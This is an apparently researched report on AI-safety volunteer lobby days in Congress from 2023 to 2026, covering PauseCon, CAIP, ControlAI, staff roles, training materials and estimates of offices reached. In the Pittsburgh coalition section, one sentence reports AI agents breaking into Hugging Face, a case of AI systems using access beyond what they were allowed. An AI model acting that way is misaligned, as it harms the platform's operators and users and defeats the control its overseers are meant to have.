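# Lobby days by AI safety volunteers in the US Congress and state capitals, 2023 to 2026

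## What a lobby day is and who has held them

A lobby day is a planned day or series of days when a group's supporters visit legislators' offices to make the same requests. Groups with many different causes hold them in Washington. According to MIT's *Connecting research to policy on Capitol Hill* (2026), 25 students and postdocs from the university spent two days that spring meeting congressional staff to argue for federal science funding. Amnesty International USA holds a Youth Lobby Day on human rights.

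In 2023, the people who visited Congress out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI went individually or in very small teams. They wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Some later groups ask for a halt to frontier AI development or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In April 2026, one of these groups, PauseAI US, brought volunteers from places as far apart as New York and Anchorage to Capitol Hill to meet with the offices of their own senators and representatives.

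In this report, a volunteer is someone who lobbies unpaid. Employees of advocacy groups have also made a large share of the visits, and the groups do not always distinguish between the two in their own accounts. PauseAI US, for example, gives a single figure for its meetings with lawmakers, in a paragraph about training volunteers.

### Protests, phone campaigns, briefings and paid lobbying

On a lobby day, visitors meet indoors, usually with one or two people, and bring an agreed "ask", the specific action they want the office to take. A protest needs neither an appointment nor an office, though a group can organize both on the same day. On April 13, 2026, PauseAI volunteers met their representatives, and the group invited the public to a demonstration on the West Front Lawn of the Capitol from 4 to 6 pm, under a police permit. Other protests don't involve legislators' offices. In August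 2026, Common Dreams reported, more than 30 student activists gathered at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington and occupied its front lobby. The Sunrise Movement, one of the organizers, counted 13 arrests.

Phone and letter campaigns are harder to separate from lobby days, because organizers use the word "lobby" for them too. PauseAI Phoenix's *Grassroots action workshop* was subtitled "Lobby against dangerous AI", but it taught people to call and email. In 2025 a post titled *Urgent* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked Americans to call their senators every day until the Senate dropped a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Such campaigns can reach a much larger scale than a day of visits. ControlAI, an advocacy group, says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. But callers and letter writers miss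 the conversation of a visit, in which a staffer can ask questions and the visitor can find out who in the office handles AI.

Legislators listen to the speakers at an expert briefing for their expertise, regardless of where they live. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* described plans for one on September 16, 2026, at which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra were to address senators of both parties for an hour. Advocacy groups arrange briefings too. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) ran panels on AI's relation to subjects such as music and education. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the main purpose was to meet staffers who would otherwise not have known that the group existed.

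AI has created a lot of work for paid lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) found that lobbyists were turning from the White House to Congress in March 2026, after the Trump administration published a framework for AI policy. A hired lobbyist speaks for a client and an advocacy group's employee speaks for the group, but a volunteer can speak as a voter.

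Most people at a volunteer lobby day are volunteers, but not necessarily everyone at every meeting is. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is the fullest first-hand account of the April 2026 lobby day. Its author works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, but attended in a personal capacity. One of the meetings it describes had no constituent in the room. PauseAI US's organizing director went on behalf of a volunteer who could not attend, and took the author along.

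### Whom the visitors meet

Every resident of a US state has two senators and one representative, and so can ask three offices for a constituent meeting, which is a meeting between an office and a person who lives in the state or district it represents. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by a New Jersey resident, describes contact with the offices of Senators Cory Booker and Andy Kim and Representative Donald Norcross. Kim's and Norcross's offices gave appointments. The visit to Booker's office was a drop-in, a visit without an appointment that is usually made to leave material and get a contact. Nobody there was free to talk, and the group left with the name of someone to follow up with.

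Visitors usually meet with a staffer, an employee of the legislator's office or of a committee, rather than the legislator. On the same trip, Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas had planned to take a meeting herself, but because of a vote she could only stop in to say hello.

Which staffer visitors meet depends on the office's ranks. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Akash and hath on the forum LessWrong, lists these from most to least influential: chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, then interns and fellows. Akash learned the order by meeting dozens of staffers in 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes staff duties using 1,377 job advertisements that members' personal offices placed between about December 2014 and February 2025. The advertisements show what offices want from a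 post, which may differ from what its holder does.

- **Chief of staff.** The member's most senior adviser, who manages the office and, in the House, supervises up to 18 full-time employees. The Gerontological Society of America's *Congressional Staff*, a guide for people who contact Congress, adds that the chief of staff usually judges how legislative proposals and constituents' requests will play out politically.
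- **Legislative director.** The head of the policy staff. A Senate director manages 12 to 18 people and oversees the recommendations on how the senator should vote.
- **Legislative assistant.** The person who drafts bills and amendments, writes memos and floor statements, and meets constituents and advocacy groups. One assistant may cover as many as nine issues, and offices typically ask for no more than two years of relevant experience in Congress.
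- **Legislative correspondent.** Generally an entry-level post. Correspondents answer the mail, but they also meet constituents and interest groups, and the College of American Pathologists' *Congressional Staff Guide* notes that they may take a constituent's meeting when the legislative assistant is unavailable.

The scheduler, who manages the legislator's time, is outside this hierarchy. In some House offices the correspondent is also the staff assistant, who greets visitors and answers the phones, so a volunteer who drops in may well meet the person who answers the mail.

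Akash mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors. A volunteer can likewise expect to meet someone fairly junior who covers several other subjects and has to take the request to a superior before the office can act on it. Rank is only a rough guide to influence, though. Someone told Akash that each office is like its own start-up, and in some of them an intern whom the member trusts on a technical subject can have more influence than the title suggests.

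Green-Lowe argues that even the most unwelcome group can often get a meeting or two with a legislative correspondent, because an office finds it easier to humor the group than to offend it by refusing. Repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers are, in Green-Lowe's view, better evidence that an office takes a group seriously. Green-Lowe was appealing for donations at the time and had a strong incentive to point out that CAIP met with senior staff, but the reasoning seems sound. It is harder to apply to volunteers, because an office has its own reasons to be civil to people who can vote for or against its member. A constituent's half hour with a correspondent is therefore very weak evidence of the office's interest in AI.

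### Why committees matter

Legislators also differ greatly in how much they can do for a particular bill. One reader complained that Akash's account never mentioned committees, and Akash replied with a summary of how they work. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker of the House or the Senate's presiding officer refers it to a committee, usually on the advice of a nonpartisan official called the parliamentarian. The committee settles the text and votes on whether to send the bill on. The full chamber usually does not debate the bill before then. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which bills the committee considers and for how long, and can let a bill die by never bringing it up. A bill also needs at least one committee member willing to push for it.

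Congress has no AI committee. Akash thought one could usually narrow an AI bill's likely destinations to one to three committees in each chamber. Sometimes a bill goes to several, and then any of them can stop it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which PauseAI US endorses, in September 2025. It was still in the Senate Commerce Committee when the volunteers arrived in April 2026.

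This creates a difficulty for any lobby day that relies on constituents, because volunteers visit the legislators who represent them. If nobody from a chair's state or district signs up, the chair hears from no constituents. PauseAI US prepared additional asks for members of the relevant committees, but these were of limited use to the New Jersey group, whose representatives were all Democrats while Republicans controlled the committees. The 2025 phone campaign got around the problem by asking people to contact Budget Committee members even from out of state, and to explain that they were calling because of the member's role on the committee. However, out-of-state callers could not speak as constituents.

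### The groups

**The Center for AI Policy (CAIP)** began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team soon left. By January 2025 it had a paid staff of ten, so most of its visitors to Congress were employees. As a 501(c)(4) organization, it could campaign openly for particular laws and candidates. In 2025 Green-Lowe warned that it would have to close within 30 days without new funding. CAIP is separate from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where Akash worked.

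**PauseAI US** is a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development and is largely separate from the global PauseAI organization. It has a small paid staff and, by its own count, more than 50 volunteer-led local groups in 25 states. Most participants in its lobby days are volunteers, though its organizing director also attends meetings. As a 501(c)(3) charity, it may do only a limited amount of lobbying.

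**ControlAI** seeks a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Since mid-2025 its US operation, directed by Connor Leahy, has briefed members of Congress and their staff. ControlAI runs these briefings as a professional organization, and its supporters take part mainly by sending messages and joining local "Citizens Chapters".

**Torchbearer Community** is a membership group active in several countries. Under what it calls the Direct Institutional Plan, members contact politicians, journalists and civil servants themselves. The group's *Our impact* reports dozens of in-person meetings with politicians but does not give the number held in the United States. The visitors appear to be volunteers who arrange meetings one at a time. The group also builds MicroCommit, a tool for sending messages to lawmakers. It has used the tool together with ControlAI, so the two groups' message counts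 probably overlap.

**Encode**, formerly Encode Justice, started in 2020 as a single-issue campaign. According to *Encode Justice for Safe and Equitable AI*, 15-year-old Sneha Revanur rallied classmates against a California ballot measure that would have let judges use algorithms in deciding whom to release before trial. The campaign grew into a student network and later took up risks from advanced AI. Encode lists among its activities "weeks of action" in Washington, spent lobbying on Capitol Hill. These sound very much like lobby days, but Encode does not give their dates or say how many participants were students and how many were employees.

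### The visits by date

The table covers visits to Congress. In its fourth column, "yes" means that unpaid supporters visited legislators' offices, on planned days, with shared asks.

| Date | Visit | Visitors | Volunteer lobby day? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | Akash's meetings with staffers | One CAIS employee | No, a forerunner | Akash and hath |
| From June 2023 | CAIP's meetings with staffers | Four volunteers at first, then employees | No, a forerunner | Green-Lowe |
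| February 24, 2025 | CAIP's demonstration day | Student teams, with CAIP's staff | No, a forerunner | Green-Lowe |
| From mid-2025 | ControlAI's briefings | Employees | No, staff briefings | ControlAI |
| Autumn 2025 | CAIP's national day of action | Hundreds of volunteers, as planned | Unconfirmed | Green-Lowe |
| April 13–14, 2026 | PauseCon | PauseAI US's volunteers | Yes | *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* |
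| Undated | Encode's weeks of action | Not stated | Possibly | Encode |

CAIP's demonstration day is the most borderline case. Students traveled to Washington from 14 universities, but they set up exhibits in the Rayburn House Office Building and the staffers came to them. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* called this a "tech exhibition". The national day of action would easily have qualified as a lobby day, but Green-Lowe announced it in the same post that warned of closure, and there is no sign that it took place.

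That leaves PauseCon as the only event that certainly fits. PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* describes it as the group's first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. No later volunteer lobby day in Congress on AI risk has come to light, including in the autumn of 2026. Smaller visits may well have happened, since a few volunteers visiting one senator's office would leave little public record.

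## How volunteers are recruited, trained and given meetings

PauseCon ran from Saturday, April 11 to Tuesday, April 14, 2026. Volunteers arrived and socialized on Saturday, trained on Sunday, and visited Congress on Monday and Tuesday. By that weekend, PauseAI US had done the slowest part of the work, finding the volunteers and getting them appointments.

### Finding the volunteers

People had to apply to attend the conference. Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum on February 16. The first application deadline was four days later, about seven and a half weeks before the first meetings. PauseAI US could not have waited much longer for names, because nobody can request a constituent meeting without knowing which constituent will come, and De Simone advises allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting.

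PauseAI US's local groups were the obvious place to look for applicants. It had about 30 groups in April, hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year, and has since counted more than 50. PauseAI advises anyone starting a group to begin with friends, classmates and coworkers, and then to hand out flyers, approach climate groups and unions, and ask professors to forward an email to their students. It recommends ending every approach with an invitation to something soon, such as a meeting the next evening. The organizer then talks to each new volunteer individually and agrees on a role. One suggested role, "Congressional outreach specialist", involves running letter and phone campaigns and scheduling the group's meetings with congressional offices, so most members may never book a meeting themselves.

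Local organizers swapped recruiting methods at PauseCon. One had talked to people waiting in line at a music festival, and others immediately made plans to do the same. Another had set up a table with a petition. Passersby who saw "AI" on the banner asked whether the organizer was for it or against it, and many signed as soon as they heard "against". This is a quick way to find people who dislike AI, but someone who signs this way may be far from ready to explain to a staffer why the United States should negotiate a treaty.

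### A day of training

On Sunday the volunteers attended a full day of workshops and prepared for their meetings. The organizers told everyone to lead with the same requests, on a treaty and on the risk of extinction, and to state their real concerns frankly. They also told volunteers to be nonviolent and to follow the law scrupulously.

Several slides covered the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics treat as acceptable. PauseAI US wants to shift it until a treaty halting frontier AI is a mainstream idea. By this reasoning, a volunteer who makes the full demand achieves something even if the office rejects it. A lobbyist who needed to pass a bill this year would usually ask for less.

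The training was less consistent about tone. One talk called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", while the lobbying workshop taught people to have polite, professional conversations. The attendee from New Jersey who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noticed the mismatch but thought it did not last long. By this account, nobody at the workshop encouraged volunteers to yell at people on social media, and the leaders' recommendations were more reasonable than arguments online had led the attendee to expect. This is the opinion of one sympathetic participant with much more background in the subject than most volunteers have.

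Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a guest speaker, disagreed with the hosts about wording. He advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty is a specific kind of agreement that the Senate has to ratify. The New Jersey attendee thought this was good advice for a think-tank expert but unnecessary for a worried constituent, and added that "treaty" fits on a sign. The attendee is probably right about first meetings, since constituents don't need to know ratification procedure to be taken seriously. But a staffer who asks how the agreement would take effect will want the more exact term.

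Leahy also suggested presenting the proposals as common sense, by saying that of course nobody should build something smarter than themselves, and that of course countries in an arms race sit down to negotiate.

### Binders, guides and cheat sheets

The binders De Simone made for the conference lacked a graphic collecting statements about AI risk by politicians of both parties, because De Simone first saw it on Tuesday, when the New Jersey attendee brought it up over lunch. They printed a copy for the last meeting of the day. The attendee concluded that people should send their best material to allied groups without waiting to be asked.

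PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, which credits De Simone, is written for people who have never lobbied and are organizing a meeting on their own. It advises volunteers to look up the legislator's statements on AI, committee seats, bills and general priorities before the meeting, and to work out how AI bears on them. For example, a legislator who cares about labor may worry about job losses, and one who cares about national security may worry about malicious use.

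De Simone's sample meeting lasts 30 minutes. After five minutes of introductions, the volunteer spends ten minutes on the issue, told as a story that moves from the background to the problem, the volunteer's own stake in it (in the example, a parent's fear for a child's future), a solution, and what lawmakers can do. The request takes five minutes, and De Simone warns that the staffer will probably promise to answer later. The last ten minutes are for questions to the staffer, such as what else is happening in Congress on the subject. The volunteer sends a thank-you email immediately afterwards, writes again two weeks later, and considers a second meeting after four weeks or more.

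*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Alon Torres, April 2026) contains two more documents for meetings with congressional offices in Washington. One is a briefing to leave with the office. The other, *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, is a single page for the visitor, with a timetable and short replies to eleven common objections. If a staffer says the risk sounds like science fiction, for instance, the visitor answers that the people building the technology are the ones warning about it. Torres also recommends that visitors admit when they don't know something, watch what the staffer writes down, accept coffee if offered, and ask for introductions to colleagues.

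Torres's plan for the half hour has the visitor present for 20 minutes, compared with ten in De Simone's. After a two-minute opening, Torres allots five minutes to who is concerned, seven to key concepts and eight to solutions, leaving eight for questions and the ask. Torres also warns visitors not to dominate the conversation, which is difficult on that timetable. De Simone's plan seems better for a constituent, because a staffer can read about the technology later, while the visitor has no other easy way to find out what the office thinks.

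They also give conflicting advice about tailoring the message. De Simone wants volunteers to fit it to the legislator's interests, but Torres advises against changing it for each audience. A volunteer could follow both by using different examples for different offices while keeping the request the same.

Torres's four-page *AI Safety Briefing* (2026) contains polls, news headlines, quotations from the heads of AI companies, recent incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, and a list of next steps. De Simone recommends a two-page summary, and the founder of a coalition in Pittsburgh leaves one page. Four pages give a staffer more to check and quote, but they go out of date faster. The briefing's first page lists events from "this month", so anyone using it after April would have had to revise it.

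One item on the cheat sheet could mislead volunteers about their prospects. Torres attributes some of the advice to ControlAI's experience of more than 140 "congressional briefings", and encourages visitors to persist because one in three of the people briefed took a public stance. But in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an earlier version of those lessons, the same ratio refers to members of the British Parliament, so volunteers have no good basis for expecting one in three congressional offices to take a public stance.

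Torres drew on material from both ControlAI and PauseAI, and refers visitors for training to Torchbearer Community, which was still building a structured program for new advocates. These groups have a person in common as well as printed material. Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team* traces the group's start in 2025 to a call from Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. So similar advice from ControlAI, Torchbearer and a PauseCon guest speaker does not amount to three independent findings about what works on staffers.

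### Getting into the offices

A volunteer working alone asks for a meeting through the form on the legislator's website, or by email or phone if there is no form. De Simone advises calling the office if two weeks pass without an answer. For PauseCon, De Simone scheduled meetings centrally for at least 60 people. De Simone had previously lobbied on statewide environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California that involved meetings with about 60 legislative offices.

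De Simone writes in the guide that "if you're persistent enough, you will get a meeting." PauseCon suggests that this isn't always true, at least when the dates are fixed, because even an experienced organizer could not get an appointment with every relevant office. Volunteers without an appointment dropped in, as the New Jersey group did at Senator Booker's office. Dropping in makes some use of the trip, but it postpones the substantive conversation to a date when the volunteer will probably be back home.

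PauseAI US planned Tuesday as a "spillover day" for meetings that did not fit into Monday. It promised volunteers who had to leave early that it would try to schedule all their meetings on Monday. The New Jersey attendee needed both days. On Monday the attendee joined a meeting with Representative Robert Menendez's office, led by one of his constituents, and then the visit to Booker's office. On Tuesday several volunteers met a staffer of Senator Kim. The attendee then hurried across Capitol Hill for a solo meeting with Representative Norcross's office, because a staffer there had asked to move it earlier. Two staffers attended instead of one.

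Votes limited Representative Escobar to a brief hello, and other volunteers also lost time with a legislator that way. The attendee had heard that Congress is often chaotic just after a recess, which is when PauseCon took place. Organizers can do little about this except prepare volunteers to make the same case to a staffer.

One benefit of the last-minute changes was that the attendee could go with De Simone to Escobar's office, where the attendee explained the technology and De Simone handled policy. At another meeting, the attendee had covered policy while an engineer talked about AI. The attendee could have done both parts alone but thought the meetings went better in pairs. De Simone's guide also recommends bringing several people from different backgrounds, mainly because this gives the office more personal stories and makes constituents' concern more visible.

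### The rally

Late on Monday afternoon the volunteers joined PauseAI's demonstration outside the Capitol, which was also open to people who had not applied to PauseCon, the group's conference. Anthony Fleming, who runs PauseAI's Washington group, organized the demonstration, and the Washington group's sign-up page at one point listed 53 people as going. Helpers carried hundreds of pounds of signs and supplies to the lawn and back. Some of the volunteers had made signs at an informal PauseCon session.

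Some passersby stopped to talk, but few other outsiders paid attention. The attendee supposed that people in Washington see so many protests that they are largely immune to them. There is no sign that any legislator's office noticed the rally. The attendee still valued it for making participants feel like part of a group that stands up to Congress. It was the attendee's first protest and made them more likely to go to another, which is some help to a campaign that depends on people coming back.

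### Exhibits instead of appointments

For its demonstration day in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had staffers come to student teams' exhibits instead of seeking appointments with them. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois also came and stayed for half an hour. CAIP said visitors tested tools that designed new viruses, created fake audio and "misrepresented drone deployments". It later said the exhibits showed how AI can design bioweapons, seize control of armed drones and control humanoid robots. Seizing drones is much more serious than misrepresenting where they are, so the later description may be exaggerated, unless it refers to another exhibit.

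In *U.S. Capitol*, one presenter recalled showing research with Andrew Bell on AI safety and explainability (methods for working out why a model gives a particular answer).

This format needs volunteers with technical skills, and where they live matters less. The press release called the teams "leading AI research groups", while Green-Lowe described the exhibition to donors as CAIP's first in-person grassroots event. Both descriptions may be fair, but a staffer would listen to a researcher for their expertise and to a student from the member's district because the student can vote there. An exhibition makes good use of expertise but rather poor use of constituents' votes, because staffers choose whether to come and can skip the team from their member's district.

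Green-Lowe planned to use the volunteers as constituents later. The argument was that a coalition of 20 student AI safety groups is harder to dismiss than a single group, which can seem idealistic and perhaps naive. After the exhibition, CAIP expanded its network to 25 colleges and began looking for volunteers in the national associations of social workers, teachers, psychologists and firefighters. It hoped to bring these volunteers to Washington for the national day of action.

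Before the planned day of action, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was shutting down for lack of funding after two years of advocacy, which puts the closure around the middle of 2025. It left open a revival if new donations came in, and said it might still support some small projects. The day of action almost certainly did not take place, because bringing hundreds of people to Washington would have been a much larger project.

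### Encode's weeks of action

Encode mentions its weeks of action in a single undated line. The same page features Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of a California AI safety bill and a photograph from a meeting between Encode's founder and Vice President Kamala Harris, so the weeks of action probably began in 2024 or earlier.

The participants may have discussed the same issues as Encode's other work in Congress. Encode organized an event on Capitol Hill with Senators Ted Cruz, Dick Durbin and Amy Klobuchar in support of two bills against deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act. It also led a coalition that worked with Congress on a policy for AI in nuclear weapons systems, which passed as part of the defense authorization act for 2025. If the volunteers lobbied mainly on deepfakes, the weeks of action would still count as lobby days but would have little to do with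 catastrophic risk.

### A part-time coalition in Pittsburgh

Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, got a meeting with a House office without a national organizer. Blair founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026 and spends two to six hours a week on it. The coalition recruits organizations, and its early members included the League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union. Recruitment then slowed, and Blair isn't sure why. Blair had expected to need at least 15 member organizations before an office would take the coalition seriously, but far fewer were enough. A simple website listing the members helped show that the coalition was credible.

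Blair recommends calling the legislator's local district office and asking to meet in person. De Simone ranks an in-person district meeting third, below a video call with the Washington office, because district staff mostly help constituents with individual problems while Washington staff handle policy. Blair suggests using the district meeting to reach Washington staff. With a senator, for example, the visitor gets the name of the Washington staffer who covers AI from the local office, then arranges a video call. Starting with the district office seems better for someone who cannot easily travel, and it can also be quicker. Blair found that offices could often schedule a meeting within a week, although one local office had still not responded.

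After the first meeting, Blair had a contact in the House office. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Blair sent the office news coverage and analysis. This led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant responsible for AI, who has welcomed further updates. Lobby days have to be scheduled months ahead, so one would coincide with such an event only by chance.

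Blair thinks someone who avoided the same mistakes could get a first meeting about a month after founding a coalition. Blair admits that this estimate comes from one founder's experience with one office. The estimate also leaves out how much depends on the founder, who has to keep finding news worth sending and the time to send it.

### Who learns to book a meeting

Blair had to learn to arrange meetings, while De Simone booked them for all the volunteers at PauseCon. The New Jersey attendee was a little sad about this, since booking seemed one of the hardest steps, but thought De Simone was obviously right. It is hard to disagree, because all the visits were scheduled within two days, and a single organizer can put constituents of the same senator into one meeting and rearrange the schedule when an office changes the time.

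The disadvantage is that volunteers have to get any second meeting without De Simone's help, though PauseAI US urged them to follow up after the first. One local organizer at PauseCon described patiently pestering a representative's office for weeks until it relented. The other volunteers heard the story but went home without having made such a call themselves.

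## How many offices were reached

De Simone booked the meetings at PauseCon, so PauseAI US presumably has a list of the offices its volunteers visited. The public estimates are less exact and cover volunteers rather than offices. De Simone writes in *A future worth fighting for*, the text of a speech from the rally, that dozens of volunteers from 18 states met with their representatives in Congress. The New Jersey attendee said sixty or more people had meetings. De Simone also counted close to 100 people at the rally, but anyone could join it, so that figure doesn't show how many people lobbied.

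ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported in March that the group had briefed more than 90 congressional offices. The table lists these figures next to the older ones.

| Period | Who visited | Total | Unit | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | One employee of the Center for AI Safety | About 50–70 | Meetings with staffers | Akash and hath |
| June 2023 to spring 2025 | CAIP's first volunteers, then its employees | 406 | Meetings | Green-Lowe |
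| August to late 2024 | PauseAI US's organizing director | 16 | Offices | De Simone |
| Mid-2025 to March 2026 | ControlAI's employees | More than 90 | Offices | Andrea Miotti |
| Mid-2025 onward | ControlAI's employees | More than 100 | Briefings, or people briefed | ControlAI |
| April 13–14, 2026 | PauseCon's volunteers | At least 60 | People with meetings | The New Jersey attendee |
| April 13–14, 2026 | PauseCon's volunteers | 18 | Volunteers' home states | De Simone |

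Only the PauseCon rows are mainly about volunteers. CAIP's first volunteers must have held some of its 406 meetings, but employees probably held most. The other totals come entirely from people whose job was to influence AI policy.

### Why the totals cannot be added

Adding one figure for each of these five efforts gives a total of more than 600. Congress has 535 voting members (100 senators and 435 representatives), so the total cannot be the number of offices reached.

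The most useful measure of how widely a campaign has spread is the number of distinct offices it reached, counting each legislator's office once however many meetings it gave. Other measures can differ widely from this one, as the New Jersey volunteers' meetings show. Several volunteers met one staffer from Senator Kim's office, while one volunteer met two staffers from Representative Norcross's office. Each meeting reached one office, but counting volunteers would give more weight to the first, and counting people briefed would give more weight to the second.

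CAIP's total is the largest and also the hardest to convert into a number of offices, because its employees kept going back to the same people. Green-Lowe writes that CAIP had half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. CAIP held 406 meetings in slightly less than eight quarters, or a little over 50 a quarter, so it cannot have been seeing a majority of Congress's offices every three months. Perhaps Green-Lowe meant the staffers who handle AI for the most relevant members and committees, or was describing the pace that CAIP reached once it had ten employees. Some of the meetings were with committee lawyers, who do not work in any legislator's personal office. The number of distinct offices was probably nearer 100 than 400, but this is a guess.

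The number of meetings is not a good measure of effort either. CAIP averaged about six full-time positions, or fewer than 70 meetings per position over the whole period. Akash held roughly that many in two months. But Akash sent a mass email to technology policy staffers and met those who replied, some of them over Zoom, while CAIP's employees also wrote model legislation, ran events and maintained existing relationships. Akash's figure is also imprecise. The interviewer at one point says "60-80" meetings, and Akash does not correct it.

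ControlAI writes that it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff, and elsewhere on the same page that it has given more than 100 briefings. These counts can differ, since several people can attend one briefing. ControlAI may well have reached more offices since March, when Miotti reported 90, but these figures do not establish that, because 90 offices could easily include 100 members and staff.

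The groups' totals would overlap even if each group counted every office only once. In 2024 De Simone chose offices from both parties and focused on the House science committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and a bipartisan House task force on AI. CAIP also focused on key offices and relevant committees. An office whose member sits on one of these committees may have heard from every group in the table, and hundreds of other offices may not have heard from any.

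De Simone reached 16 offices, a small but clear count. De Simone planned to speak with more than 50 others over the next six months, which would have required about twice the earlier pace. Those planned conversations do not count toward the total of offices reached.

### The most that sixty volunteers could reach

The number of offices reached at PauseCon is unknown, but the number of volunteers and the number of states they come from limit it. If sixty volunteers come from 18 states and each meets only the offices that represent them, they can reach at most 36 Senate offices, two per state, and 60 House offices, provided no two volunteers live in the same district. The maximum is therefore 96 offices, or 18% of the 535.

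This figure is an upper limit for sixty people, not a count of the offices PauseCon's volunteers reached. The attendee's figure was "at least" sixty, and each additional volunteer from a new district would raise the limit by one. People can also stand in for an absent constituent, as happened with Representative Escobar's office, so a group can reach an office that represents none of the people present.

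De Simone implies that volunteers from each of the 18 states met with at least one of their own state's congressional offices. If so, they reached at least 18 offices, because no member of Congress represents two states.

The number of offices reached is probably well below 96, because members of the same local group often share a representative and some offices gave no appointment. It also depends on whether a drop-in, such as the one at Senator Booker's office, counts on its own or only after the follow-up.

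The International Justice Mission (IJM), a charity that works against slavery and violence, publishes a much fuller tally of its own lobbying. IJM's *2025 Advocacy Summit By The Numbers* (2026) lists 288 attendees from 42 states and 219 confirmed meetings, 83 in the Senate and 136 in the House. It also lists 101 Democratic offices, 116 Republican and two independent. These add up to 219 too, so each office seems to have given one meeting. If so, IJM reached 83 of the 84 Senate offices for those 42 states, but only about one House office for every two attendees.

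At the same rate, sixty volunteers from 18 states would reach about 28 House offices. Adding those states' 36 Senate offices gives 64, or 12% of Congress. This is a very rough estimate for PauseCon. The number could be higher, because a smaller group should have fewer people sharing a district. It could also be lower, because PauseAI US was holding its first nationwide conference of the kind and may have found offices harder to get into than IJM did.

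A small group can visit many offices if its members don't have to be constituents. Population Association of America's *50 Meetings in One Impactful Day!* (2026) describes a small delegation from 10 states that met with 50 offices on March 11, 2026. The delegation, made up of the association's officers and other invited participants, came to talk to key members and staff about federally funded population research. If PauseCon's sixty or more volunteers reached about 64 offices, they reached only slightly more, and over two days. But most of the offices PauseCon reached would have heard from a constituent, which a count of offices doesn't show.

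### The "140+ congressional briefings"

Torres cites "140+ congressional briefings" on the *Meeting Cheat Sheet* and on its download page. That total is wrong, and volunteers may have brought it into offices.

The sheet links to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, a policy advisor at ControlAI. García Martínez explains that all 140 briefings were with British parliamentarians or their teams, between September 2024 and February 2026, so none took place in the US Congress. Members of the House of Commons accounted for 42%, members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%. Only staffers attended 14 of the 140 briefings, so the title slightly overstates the number of lawmakers briefed.

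The mistake is easy to make because "lawmakers" could mean legislators in either country, and García Martínez quotes an American advocate at some length on how little congressional offices know about AI. ControlAI was also briefing Congress by then, but that work was separate, and its total in March was a little over 90 offices.

The error matters because a parliamentarian attended 126 of the 140 British meetings, or 90%, while only 16 of IJM's 219 meetings in Washington, about 7%, were with a member of Congress. Akash's 50 to 70 meetings with staffers led to introductions to just two members. García Martínez's advice to be honest and to accept the coffee should work in either place. Advice on getting a commitment is less likely to carry over to Washington, where the person who could make one is usually not in the room.

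García Martínez's figures are still better than most in the table because they separate first briefings from follow-up meetings, of which there were at least ten more, and parliamentarians from staff. The figure of 140 can therefore be read as roughly the number of different parliamentarians' teams that ControlAI reached. Green-Lowe did not divide CAIP's 406 meetings in this way, so readers can only guess how many offices CAIP reached.

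ControlAI's British total has since grown to over 150 parliamentarians, along with the Prime Minister's office, by its own count. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*, an outside analysis, counts more than 160 meetings by May 5, 2026. American readers could also misread the total of 279 lawmakers briefed, which Andrea Miotti gave in March and listed separately from the 90 congressional offices. More than 100 of the 279 were in Canada and Germany, and García Martínez alone had briefed 126 in Britain, so at most about 50 were members of Congress, and possibly none were.

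### What lobbying disclosures can check

Nearly all of these totals come from the visitors or their employers. Federal lobbying reports offer a partial check, though the lobbying organizations fill them in themselves. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that do more than a small amount of paid lobbying to register and to report every quarter. Each report lists the organization and its paid lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. It also gives an estimate of lobbying income or expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

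One *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by Jeffrey H. Starr, covers lobbying from January to March 2026 on issues including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". It names six lobbyists, including the former congressman Chris Stewart and several people who used to work for members of Congress. The issues it lists fall under defense, trade, the budget and science, and the bills include the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which PauseAI US also endorses. Professionals therefore reported lobbying on that bill before the volunteers arrived in April.

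The same person could not find out whom the professionals met. For each of the four areas, the report lists the contacts only as the US Senate and the US House of Representatives, so the entry would be the same for one meeting in each chamber as for a hundred. A filing by CAIP could therefore support its claim to have lobbied Congress, and might show whether it spent enough to make 406 meetings plausible, but it could not confirm that number or show how many different offices the meetings reached.

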